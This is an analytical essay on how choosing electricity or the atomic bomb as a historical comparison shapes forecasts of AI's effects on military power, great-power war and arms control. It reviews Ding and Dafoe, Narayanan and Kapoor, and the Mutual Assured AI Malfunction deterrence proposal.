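# Choosing historical reference classes to forecast AI's effects on war and world power

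## What a reference class is and what a forecast about AI and war must say

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect war and the balance of power between states usually start from an older technology. A forecaster who takes electricity as the model expects slow change. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the electrical inventions of the 1870s and 1880s spread through armed forces over many decades. A forecaster who starts from the atomic bomb expects a sudden shift. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities within a month. Both forecasters may be looking at the same AI systems and armies, and much of the difference between their forecasts comes from which older technology they compare AI to.

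### Reference classes, base rates and the outside view

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome of interest happened. If 30 of 100 comparable building projects finished on time, the base rate for finishing on time is 30 per cent, and someone who knows nothing else about the next project should start from that figure.

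In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned this into a procedure for experts. They separate information about the case in hand from information about how similar cases turned out. People rely on the first kind and neglect the second, which is why scientists and writers with long experience of missed deadlines keep underestimating how long the next project will take. Kahneman and Tversky recommend an "external approach", which means asking how long such projects usually last before asking what might delay this one. Forecasters now call this the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, attributes overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view, which bases a prediction on the plans and scenarios of the particular case.

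A forecaster who takes the outside view still uses the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Suppose the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. A rough score for this skill is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where zero means guessing and one means perfect foresight. The corrected forecast moves that fraction of the way from the average to the publisher's estimate: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book of this kind.

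Someone forecasting AI and war has a strong impression of the case, the equivalent of the 12,000, but lacks the other two numbers. There is no agreed class to average over, and no long record of similar forecasts from which to judge how reliable the impression is.

### An analogy is a class with one member

Most comparisons between AI and an older technology are analogies, which argue from one case to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives Aristotle's model of such an argument. Fighting their neighbours the Phocians was an evil to the Thebans, so war against neighbours is an evil. The Thebans are neighbours of Athens, so it would be an evil for Athens to fight them. The second step is a deduction, but the first is risky because it draws a rule about all wars between neighbours from a single war. *Arguments by Analogy and What We Can Learn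 about Them from Aristotle* (2014) discusses the analysis of the philosopher Trudy Govier, who calls this a hasty generalisation, typically from one case.

An analogy is a reference class with one member, so the base rate it gives can only be zero or 100 per cent. For example, the share of technologies that changed the balance of power within a decade of their founding discovery is 100 per cent if the class contains only the atomic bomb, and zero if it contains only electricity. Very few people who draw these comparisons would bet at either rate, so they must be using some other judgement to moderate their forecasts, usually without stating it.

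Adding more similarities does not solve this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy, partly because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments, but it would be absurd to infer that equal lines gather in flocks because swans of one colour do. A shared feature helps only if it is relevant to the outcome. Bomb-making and advanced AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, which matters to whether states could police an agreement but much less to how fast an army will reorganise itself.

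The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that give a conclusion some degree of probability from arguments that only show it deserves consideration. A single case works well for the second kind. The atomic bomb is good evidence that seven years can be enough to get from a laboratory discovery to a weapon that changes world politics, but one case can't show how often that happens.

### The reference class problem

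Collecting more cases creates another problem, because every case belongs to many classes. The English logician John Venn illustrated this in the nineteenth century with an invented patient, John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is thinking of moving to Madeira. If nine in ten English people do badly there but nine in ten consumptives do well, the forecast for Smith depends on which class the forecaster uses.

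Made-up death counts show how little we can conclude from the two rates. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives travel to Madeira, and 100 people belong to both groups.

| | English, not consumptive (900 people) | Consumptive, not English (900 people) | Both (100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible world | 900 die | 100 die | none die |
| Another possible world | 800 die | none die | all 100 die |

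In each row, 900 of the 1,000 English travellers die and 100 of the 1,000 consumptives die. The death rates for the two classes, 90 per cent and 10 per cent, are therefore accurate in both worlds. Yet for people like John Smith the rate is zero in one world and 100 per cent in the other. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to several classes with different base rates, and the data alone don't determine which to use.

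Venn advised counting consumptive Englishmen separately wherever there are enough of them. More generally, he wanted a class whose members resemble the individual in as many ways as possible, provided the class stays large enough to give steady figures. Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher most closely associated with the problem, gave a similar rule: use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works when each class contains the next, as with men, men of fifty and miners of fifty. But the English and the consumptives only overlap, so if nobody has counted consumptive Englishmen, the rule doesn't determine which class to use.

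Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a defect of the frequency theory, which equates a probability with the share of cases in a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the rival theories, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief. Someone who says "10 per cent is simply my judgement" about John Smith still needs a reason for not saying 90. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The probability of death given that one is English and the probability given that one is consumptive are then different probabilities, and they do not conflict. He concedes that this does not settle which one a person should act on.

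*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who estimates many individual probabilities together, but cannot solve it for one individual taken alone. A government asking how AI will affect its security is estimating a single case, unlike a life insurer, which estimates many.

### Why technology is a hard case

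Kahneman and Tversky recognized that their method would be hard to apply to new technology. They list the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 among the questions with almost no usable record, and they say the costs of developing different novel products may differ too much to compare. The method is even harder to apply when the forecast also involves war and world power.

One difficulty is that there are few cases. An insurer can count millions of lives, but inventions on the scale of electricity or the atomic bomb number a few dozen at most, and scholars disagree about which to include. Ding and Dafoe point to a systematic review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not mention electricity. A forecaster who computed a base rate from those 60 cases would leave out the precedent that many people think is closest to AI.

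Each case also takes decades, and its length depends on the starting date. The first atomic bomb test came seven years after the discovery of fission but 49 years after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. Electricity took 43 years from the practical dynamo of 1871 to the outbreak of the First World War, in which it played a notable part. The bomb is therefore the "fast" precedent if counted from fission and the "slow" one if counted from radioactivity. Both starting dates are defensible, and AI raises the same problem, since it can be dated from the first research programmes of the 1950s or from the chatbots of the 2020s.

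A technology's effects are also hard to separate from other causes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, counts the Cold War as part of the nuclear case because Hatz thinks neither the technology nor its governance can be understood apart from it. That is reasonable for a historian, but for a forecaster it means that the record of the bomb is also the record of two particular superpowers, their alliances and their memory of a recent world war. The cases are not independent of one another either. Railways came to rely on the telegraph for signalling, and computers run on electric power, so a list of ten great inventions contains fewer than ten separate trials.

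### How many comparisons are in use

Because so little constrains the choice, people have proposed many comparisons. Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…* (2023), sorts 55 of them into five groups, which cover what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for and what side effects it has. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024.

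Many of the 55, such as the brain or the stochastic parrot, have little to do with war. Two that do relate to war are listed separately under what AI is used for. The "critical strategic asset", with nuclear weapons as the example, draws officials' attention to races between states and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The "generally enabling technology", with electricity as the example, draws their attention to industry, wide adoption and the distribution of the gains. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning that it has many uses, can be improved for a long time and depends heavily on complementary inventions.

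The nuclear comparison is the dominant one in Washington. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that it has prevailed over all the others and thinks it is leading to misguided policy. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US race to develop advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

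It is less clear how much a comparison changes policy by itself. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which most people favoured policing and punishment whether they read about crime as a "beast" or a "virus", though the majority was larger in the "beast" group. He also reports that the US military's treatment of the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, supported the creation of US Cyber Command. That is a more consequential effect, but we can't tell from a single case what would have happened under another name.

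Hatz defends the nuclear analogy as a source of concepts, a warning about schemes that failed and a way to make ambitious proposals respectable. These uses have little to do with prediction, and they don't require AI and nuclear technology to be very alike. A forecast depends much more on the similarity. It can also change what it predicts. Venn noticed this danger in his insurance example, where consumptive Englishmen who had read the tables would all insure as consumptives, and the tables would go out of date. Officials who expect AI to bring a sudden, bomb-like advantage have a reason to race for it, and the race may alter the chance of war.

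### Five questions for every comparison

A forecast has to name an outcome and a period, and give a probability or a range, so that people can later check it. "AI will transform warfare" is too vague to be a forecast, because almost any future would fit it. It also helps to ask a question that makes sense for more than one technology. Kahneman and Tversky recommend this when cases look too different to compare. Development costs, for example, vary widely between projects, but the percentage by which projects overrun their budgets can be compared. The five questions below apply to electricity, the atomic bomb, railways and AI.

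1. How soon does AI change military strength? The answer is a number of years. Military strength here means how well armed forces turn their resources into fighting power, so buying software does not count until units fight or supply themselves better because of it.

2. Does it widen or narrow gaps between states? This turns on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the firms, agencies and armed forces that could use it. Some scholars expect technologies led by private firms to spread quickly and help weaker states catch up, while Ding and Dafoe expect the advantage to go to armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them.

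3. Does it raise or lower the chance of great-power war? A great power is one of the strongest states of its time, and lists differ. An answer has to say what the chance would be without AI, and over what period, since 10 per cent a decade and 10 per cent a century describe very different worlds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) invokes a line of thought going back to Thucydides, in which uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power are a cause of war.

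4. Does it make crises harder to stop? Escalation is the growth of a dispute into war, or of a war into a larger one. *Triple Risk* warns that a race would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. This needs its own question because crises could become rarer and more dangerous at once. Ten crises in a decade, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of ending in war, give about an 18 per cent chance of at least one war. Five crises at 6 per cent each give about 27 per cent.

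5. Can states limit it by agreement? Signatures are not enough; the agreement has to change what states build or use. Even a single precedent can point both ways here. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had, in the account that Hatz reports, relative success. A forecaster who chooses the nuclear comparison must still decide which of the two agreements an AI treaty would resemble.

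## AI as electricity: slow spread and broad industrial strength

The case for using electricity as the model for AI starts from the fact that armed forces contain thousands of different jobs, most of them far from the fighting, such as moving supplies, reading reports, repairing vehicles and passing on orders. A technology that could eventually help with nearly all of these jobs will help with very few at first, because people have to redesign each job around it, buy the supporting equipment and train the staff. Most of the people who can do that work have civilian employers. The change therefore comes slowly, and it favours a state with many competent engineers over one with a few brilliant laboratories. This would hold even if AI were powerful and improving quickly.

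Ding and Dafoe develop this argument in *Engines of Power*. They use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the broad, delayed change that a general-purpose technology brings to armed forces.

### How the transformation works

Breadth means that a technology contributes to many military innovations. Computers process large amounts of data for targeting, logistics and codebreaking, and their effect on an army depends on all such uses together. Ding and Dafoe contrast this with nuclear fission, whose military use was essentially limited to nuclear weapons, although those weapons affected strategy in ways that nobody foresaw. They also exclude aircraft engines, which kept improving but had a limited range of uses. The more uses a technology has, the harder it is to forecast which ones will matter.

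The delay occurs because other things have to change along with the technology, including related inventions, organisation and skills. Military strength also grows indirectly, through industry. A more productive economy can turn the same resources into better weapons and better-run forces. Ding and Dafoe rely here on the political scientist Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that economic productivity and military effectiveness were correlated.

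They infer from these features that armed forces with access to a strong civilian industry will gain more, a claim they called the "industrial dependency hypothesis" in the 2021 version of the article. A general-purpose technology has far more uses in the civilian economy than in the armed forces, so most of its development is civilian. Armed forces have to accept civilian technical standards and compete for civilian staff. Money, culture or tactics may explain why an army adopts a particular innovation, but access to a strong civilian industry affects its chances of adopting every one.

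The US Army learned this with its coastal forts. Before 1898 it preferred direct current for all its electrical projects, although civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Running separate power systems became increasingly expensive, so the army switched to alternating current. It also struggled to keep its electricians. In the years before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

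### What electricity did to armed forces, and when

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio. Electric rangefinders and communications made possible the long-range gunnery of the dreadnought, the battleship that many historians consider the main military innovation of the period. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines in the First World War. None of the electrical weapons that people at the time expected appeared. Writers in 1889 and 1896 had predicted shell-like engines that would deliver shocks on the battlefield and rays that would revolutionise war, and in 1911 a Chicago magazine imagined a war in 1950 in which invisible currents blew up ammunition stores from afar.

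The evidence on industry is weaker. Ding and Dafoe point out that electric motors made mass production easier, and that American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. But the United States also had more people and more oil, and its factories weren't bombed. Nobody has measured how much electricity contributed.

For the delay they date each stage of two innovations, comparing early adopters with late ones.

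| | Radio in navies (early) | Radio in air forces (late) | Electric firing of naval guns (early) | Electric miniguns in the US Army (late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related invention | Hertz's radio waves, 1888 | Hertz's radio waves, 1888 | Induction motor, 1886 | Induction motor, 1886 |
| First military capability | British fleet, 1900 | Aircraft radios, 1916–18 | British navy, early 1870s | 1950s |
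| First use in war | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | First World War, with very poor results | First World War | Vietnam War, 1960s |
| Wide adoption | Britain, 1914 | Germany, 1938 | Half the British battle fleet, by 1914 | 10,000 guns, 1960s |

Radio took 12 years to get from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration to British warships and 26 years to spread widely in the Royal Navy, whose global radio network was still patchy even then. In the German air force, it took 50 years. Resistance was part of the reason for these delays. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

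Some of these intervals are weak evidence. The British navy was firing guns electrically more than a decade before the induction motor appeared, so that interval can't start in 1886. The 50-year interval is long partly because there were no military aeroplanes in 1888 and the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force after 1919. The dates for radio in navies have the fewest such problems. If the breakthroughs of about 2012 in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, correspond to Hertz's demonstration, then the naval intervals imply a first military capability in 2024 and wide adoption by a leading force in 2038. Early adoption has been faster than that, since armies were already using AI in the war in Ukraine before 2024.

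Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's gestation period could last until around the 2050s, about four decades after the deep learning breakthroughs. American factories took roughly that long to electrify. Using the armed forces as the measure gives a much later date, because Ding and Dafoe put the end of electricity's military transformation at the Second World War, about 70 years after the practical dynamo, and 70 years from 2012 is 2082. They also mention evidence that general-purpose technologies have been taking less time to raise productivity, which would make the date earlier. The 2050s are a reasonable middle figure, but electricity alone would support anything from the late 2030s to the 2080s.

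### Britain, Russia and the submarine

In 1914 Russia was a first-rank power, and observers thought it was growing stronger quickly, but its electrical industry was far behind Britain's. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. It also imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers, and its own firms could not make them when the war cut off supplies.

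The consequences showed in the first weeks of the war at Tannenberg, in East Prussia, where German forces heavily defeated the Russians and captured 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. It also lacked people who could encrypt messages properly, which gave the Germans access to detailed Russian marching orders. George Back, a wartime US Army signals chief, and the historian George Thompson attributed the defeat largely to an almost total lack of signal communication.

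Russian commanders had wanted electrification. Before the war they paid for research, trained scientists, subsidised domestic firms and offered their own facilities for testing. Some of these efforts worked. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. In 1904 Russia also became the first country to jam enemy radio in combat. These successes depended on small groups of specialists, of which Russia had few.

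Ding and Dafoe use the submarine to test whether Russia would have been late with any new technology because it was poor and badly governed. The submarine entered service in the same period and also changed warfare, but had very few civilian uses. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrification. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic, and Russia's Bars class sank eight there in 1916 and 1917.

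The comparison covers the same two countries in the same period, so poverty or a general distrust of novelty should have held Russia back in both technologies. The gap was smaller in submarines, which is good evidence that something about electricity made it harder for Russia. Whether its breadth was the reason is less clear. A few crews can run 18 submarines, while an army needs thousands of telephones and trained operators, so quantity alone might explain the difference. Differences between the services might also matter, since the army failed at Tannenberg while the navy succeeded with submarines. Submarines also depended on electricity, and Russia relied on Germany for their diesel-electric engines.

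Comparing a third country would help. Japanese battleships carried radio in 1904, so a forecaster would want to know whether Japan's electrical industry was any stronger than Russia's. If it was not, military use of electricity depends less on civilian industry than the Russian case suggests. One case with one comparison can show that the mechanism operated and that Russian backwardness alone does not explain the outcome. It can't show what share of industrially weak states miss out on the military benefits, which a forecast needs. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. They add that AI differs from electricity in other ways, such as the autonomy of some systems, and that military competition today may not resemble that of 1900.

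### Three industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) supplies more cases, though the outcome it studies is economic leadership rather than fighting power. Ding thinks a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals, even if somebody else invented it. The standard explanation, as Ding (2021) describes it in his Oxford doctoral thesis, is that a country rises by dominating innovation in "leading sectors", the new and fast-growing industries around a major breakthrough, and taking the monopoly profits. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version, in which great powers became hegemons "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

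*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding, goes through his cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, British associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures. These institutions spread machinery across many industries. In the Second, Germany had the outstanding chemists and chemical industry, but the United States took the lead in productivity by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the Third, Japan dominated consumer electronics, while the United States put computers to work more widely.

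Britain is a weaker test of the two theories than Germany or Japan. It was strong in both the leading sectors of its day and diffusion, so both theories predict that it would win, and the case can only help to show how it did. Ding said in a 2025 interview with the think tank ECIPE that the book is not meant as the overarching explanation of Britain's rise, only as an account of how technology enabled it if technology was the driving force. For Germany and Japan the theories predict different outcomes, and in both cases the country that was ahead in the leading sectors failed to take the overall lead. That makes only two informative cases, a small class, although the book also has a statistical chapter on whether software engineering skills are linked to computer use across a wider range of countries.

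### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japan is the more recent of the two and the closer parallel to China today. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls that the American policy establishment of the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Under the leading-sector theory, Japan should have done so. Ding argues that it didn't because computers did not spread widely enough through the rest of its economy, above all in services. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005.

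David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan's smaller population is a simpler explanation. He puts it at about a third of the American population, so Japan would have needed three times the American output per head to match the United States. Ding replies that the population was about half, that power depends on a combination of economic size and efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's output per head peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level, and its total output reached 71 per cent.

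Those last two figures are inconsistent. With half of America's population and 85 per cent of its output per head, Japan would have had about 43 per cent of its total output, so the 71 per cent must rest on a different way of converting yen into dollars. By the lower figure, Japan never came close to overtaking the United States in total output, and Kang is right on that point. But Ding's theory is about productivity, in which a country with a smaller population can still lead, and 85 per cent is close enough that Japan's failure to go further needs an explanation.

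Kang suggests another cause, political and cultural complacency. Japan avoided economic reform, and its economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding's reply addresses population but not this argument. Complacency is a serious rival explanation because a stagnant economy buys fewer computers, so slow computerisation may have been partly a result of the stagnation.

The dispute affects forecasts about China. China has four times the American population, so it could match the United States in total output with a quarter of the output per head. On Kang's view, it could therefore catch up without leading in the use of AI. Ding answers that a large population also uses up resources for welfare and domestic security. He expects the United States to spread AI through its economy more effectively than China because it has a broader base of software engineers.

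The other reviewers ask whether the theory can forecast anything. Drezner objects that it works only in retrospect unless one can tell in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a similar complaint about training systems, which Ding seems to judge effective because diffusion followed. Ding concedes that he has not specified which arrangements work, and says that they have served the same function in forms ranging from night lectures to computer science degrees. He replies to Drezner that researchers can use patents to estimate how general a technology is, by counting the different technical classes in which its vocabulary appears. That count measures how widely inventors are applying a technology, so nobody could have used it in 1985 to predict that Japanese service firms would be slow to computerise.

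Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers at an accelerated rate, so that its self-replication drives its diffusion. Ding does not address this question, which may be the hardest one for the electricity comparison. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system that writes software can do some of the work of installing itself.

### The same comparison, the opposite forecast

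The comparison with electricity does not settle who gains from AI. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, also likens AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine and says it is not a weapon. He bases his argument on how much an innovation costs to adopt and how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it. Technologies with commercial uses generally spread faster than purely military ones, because companies sell them abroad and foreign competitors copy them. If the algorithms that armed forces need are close to civilian ones, being first brings little lasting advantage, and the gaps narrow between the United States and China and between other states. Singapore could be a leader or at least a fast follower, and countries with ample capital but few recruits, such as Australia and Israel, have a particular reason to invest.

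That is one of two scenarios, and Horowitz does not say which is more likely. In the other, the most important military uses of AI have no civilian counterpart. One such use may be a system that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Such systems would be hard to copy, so competition would stay among the leading military powers. High computing costs would also limit competition, because only the richest states and companies could afford them.

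Drezner's forecast is more general. In a 2019 article that Ding and Dafoe quote, he holds that general-purpose technology "has a greater leveling effect than prestige tech". By prestige tech he means projects such as space programmes, with high fixed costs and more state involvement. This comparison could be true even if general-purpose technologies did little levelling in absolute terms.

Ding and Dafoe start from the same fact, that civilians drive the technology, and reach the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as adopting a technology. If acquiring it is enough, adoption spreads fast and the gaps close, since any army can buy a dynamo and almost any army today can download a capable AI model. Ding and Dafoe count an army as an adopter only when it has changed how it communicates, supplies itself and fights, and by that standard Russia had barely begun to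 adopt electricity in 1914. Their standard is more useful here because Question 2 is about gaps in military strength.

Today's leaders may still fall behind. Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918 and used mainly to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, with less invested in the battleship, turned it into a floating airfield. Britain lost its lead through habit, even though it had the industry to keep it. The carrier is not a general-purpose technology, so this example doesn't refute Ding and Dafoe, but it does mean that a strong industrial base is not enough on its own.

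The answer also depends on which two states the forecaster compares. Even on Ding and Dafoe's account, the gap between two countries with large AI industries could close while both increase their lead over other countries. They say the transformation could reinforce existing balances of power, but only if the leading armed forces have stronger connections to their civilian AI sector than their challengers do.

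### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent statement of the slow view. It is about society in general, and it compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. In slides on the paper, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a large language model. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor. Early users learn what to do with the products. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster progress at the first does not remove the limits at the others.

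*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a follow-up published that September, corrected several readings of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, and by "normal" they do not mean minor or predictable. They had not predicted that AI would stop improving, and they expect its effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore found it strange that many readers had warmed to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. AI that improves itself would not change their minds either, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology. One example they give is air traffic control, which still runs on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the drawbacks.

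This makes the thesis robust but hard to test. If neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough counts as evidence, the evidence has to come from adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor say people disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. When critics asked them about 2027, the two answered that the world would look much like it did in 2025. Their work doesn't give a defence ministry a probability for 2040. They decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045, partly because they think institutions can still choose among very different futures, and they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction.

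The thesis may also be weakest for armed forces. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Sullivan, 2026), a podcast episode, Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, argues that AI may spread slowly and unevenly in civilian life, but that military AI operates under different conditions because strategic competition rewards speed. An army that modernises late may lose a war, whereas an air traffic authority that does so faces delays. The history of electricity supports him only in part. Rivalry led Russia's commanders to try to electrify, but they still lacked the engineers, and the US Navy took 15 years to absorb radio despite naval competition. Competition seems to speed adoption most when a state can buy a technology in small numbers and give it a dedicated staff, as Russia did with submarines. If the most important military uses of AI are of this kind, Sullivan's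 objection is strong and electricity is the wrong precedent for them.

### Answers to the five questions

1. Military strength changes over decades. Ding and Dafoe's figure is the 2050s, against the ten to twenty years that they found in other influential work on AI and national security. Single applications arrive much earlier, as radio did on British warships, and a forecaster who holds this view should not take them for the transformation itself.

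2. Gaps persist or widen between states with a broad base of AI engineers and states without one. Among those with such a base the position gives no firm answer, although Ding favours the United States over China. Someone who finds Horowitz's commercial scenario more convincing should expect gaps to narrow, while still calling AI the new electricity.

3. None of these authors puts a number on great-power war. The natural inference is that AI leaves the chance close to what it would otherwise have been for the next two decades or so, because no state gains a sudden lead that it could exploit or that a rival would fight to prevent. If shifts in economic power cause wars, the danger comes later, as the differences in adoption build up.

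4. On crises the position has least to offer. Electricity had its main effects in communications and intelligence, and these could widen a war by routes that nobody had planned. In 1917 British codebreakers read a German telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico, and its publication helped to bring the United States into the First World War. Horowitz expects AI to raise the pace of fighting, and he leaves its effect on nuclear crises to later research.

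5. States could not have limited electricity by treaty, since the same current lit factories and fired guns, and the position implies the same for AI as a whole. Agreements on particular weapons remain possible. They would leave most of the military effect untouched if, as Ding and Dafoe expect, AI matters more in logistics, intelligence and communications than in weapons. Verification would be difficult as well, because a state can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier but, as Horowitz notes, has no comparable way to measure its progress in AI, and so tends to assume the worst.

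## AI as nuclear weapons: sudden advantage, deterrence and control

People who prefer the nuclear comparison think one state could gain a decisive advantage from AI before others had time to copy it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in 1945. They think AI could leave a state defenceless against a rival within a year, which no government in 1900 had to fear from another country's power stations.

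Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the fullest version of this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole access to it could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defences, new drones and destructive cyberattacks, but they think the speed of invention would matter more than any single weapon. Even a nuclear arsenal might not protect a rival if the leading state learned to shoot down the rival's missiles.

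Less advanced AI could also cause mass harm by giving terrorists the skills of an expert hacker or virologist. Dangers on this scale would require new strategic thinking, as the atomic bomb did. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, would now exist mainly to avert them.

The nuclear analogy depends on AI having a threshold, which electricity never had. Hendrycks and colleagues place it at "intelligence recursion", when AI research runs without people. Once one state reaches that point, a lead of a few months could grow until no other state can catch up. Without such a threshold, the delays that Ding and Dafoe found for electricity should also apply to very capable AI. The bomb avoided most of those delays because a few aircraft and trained crews were enough to use it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic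 Screw* points out that everyone could see the effect of Hiroshima at once, which may not be true of a powerful AI system's effects.

### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower could absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Neither could gain by striking first, as long as its own cities stayed exposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 helped keep them exposed by limiting missile defences.

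Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this logic in what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no major power could trust a rival to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, so each would see a rival's attempt to build it as a threat to its survival. Each could also disrupt the attempt, because advanced AI depends on a fragile supply of chips and on huge data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily. States would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came too close, starting with spying and covert interference and escalating through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would make the attempt.

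| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What each side fears | A nuclear attack | A rival with sole control of superintelligence |
| When it acts | After the attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What the rival loses | Its cities | Its AI project |
| What each side must detect | Missile launches | Progress inside AI laboratories |
| What keeps both sides vulnerable | Limits on missile defence | Data centres that remain open to sabotage |

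Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation would arise without any treaty, but that states would have to work to maintain it. They want states to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections. Besides deterrence, their strategy includes economic competition with China and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, partly by tracking advanced chips as governments track uranium.

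### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that sabotage is too small a punishment to deter a state from pursuing an AI project. A state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one that carries on and is sabotaged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, going ahead is worth (1 − p) × 100 − 10 on average, and stopping is worth nothing. The state does better by going ahead unless p is above 90 per cent. Now suppose a nuclear attacker gains 100 if there is no retaliation and loses 1,000 if there is. If the probability of retaliation is q, attacking is worth (1 − q) × 100 − q × 1,000 on average, which turns negative once q passes about 9 per cent. A threat of retaliation can therefore deter a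 nuclear attack even if it is doubtful, while a threat of sabotage has to be almost certain to succeed. Going ahead becomes more dangerous if sabotage might lead to war, but the saboteur would run that risk too and might hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that ignores it. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but slowing a race is a much more modest goal than deterring both sides from acting.

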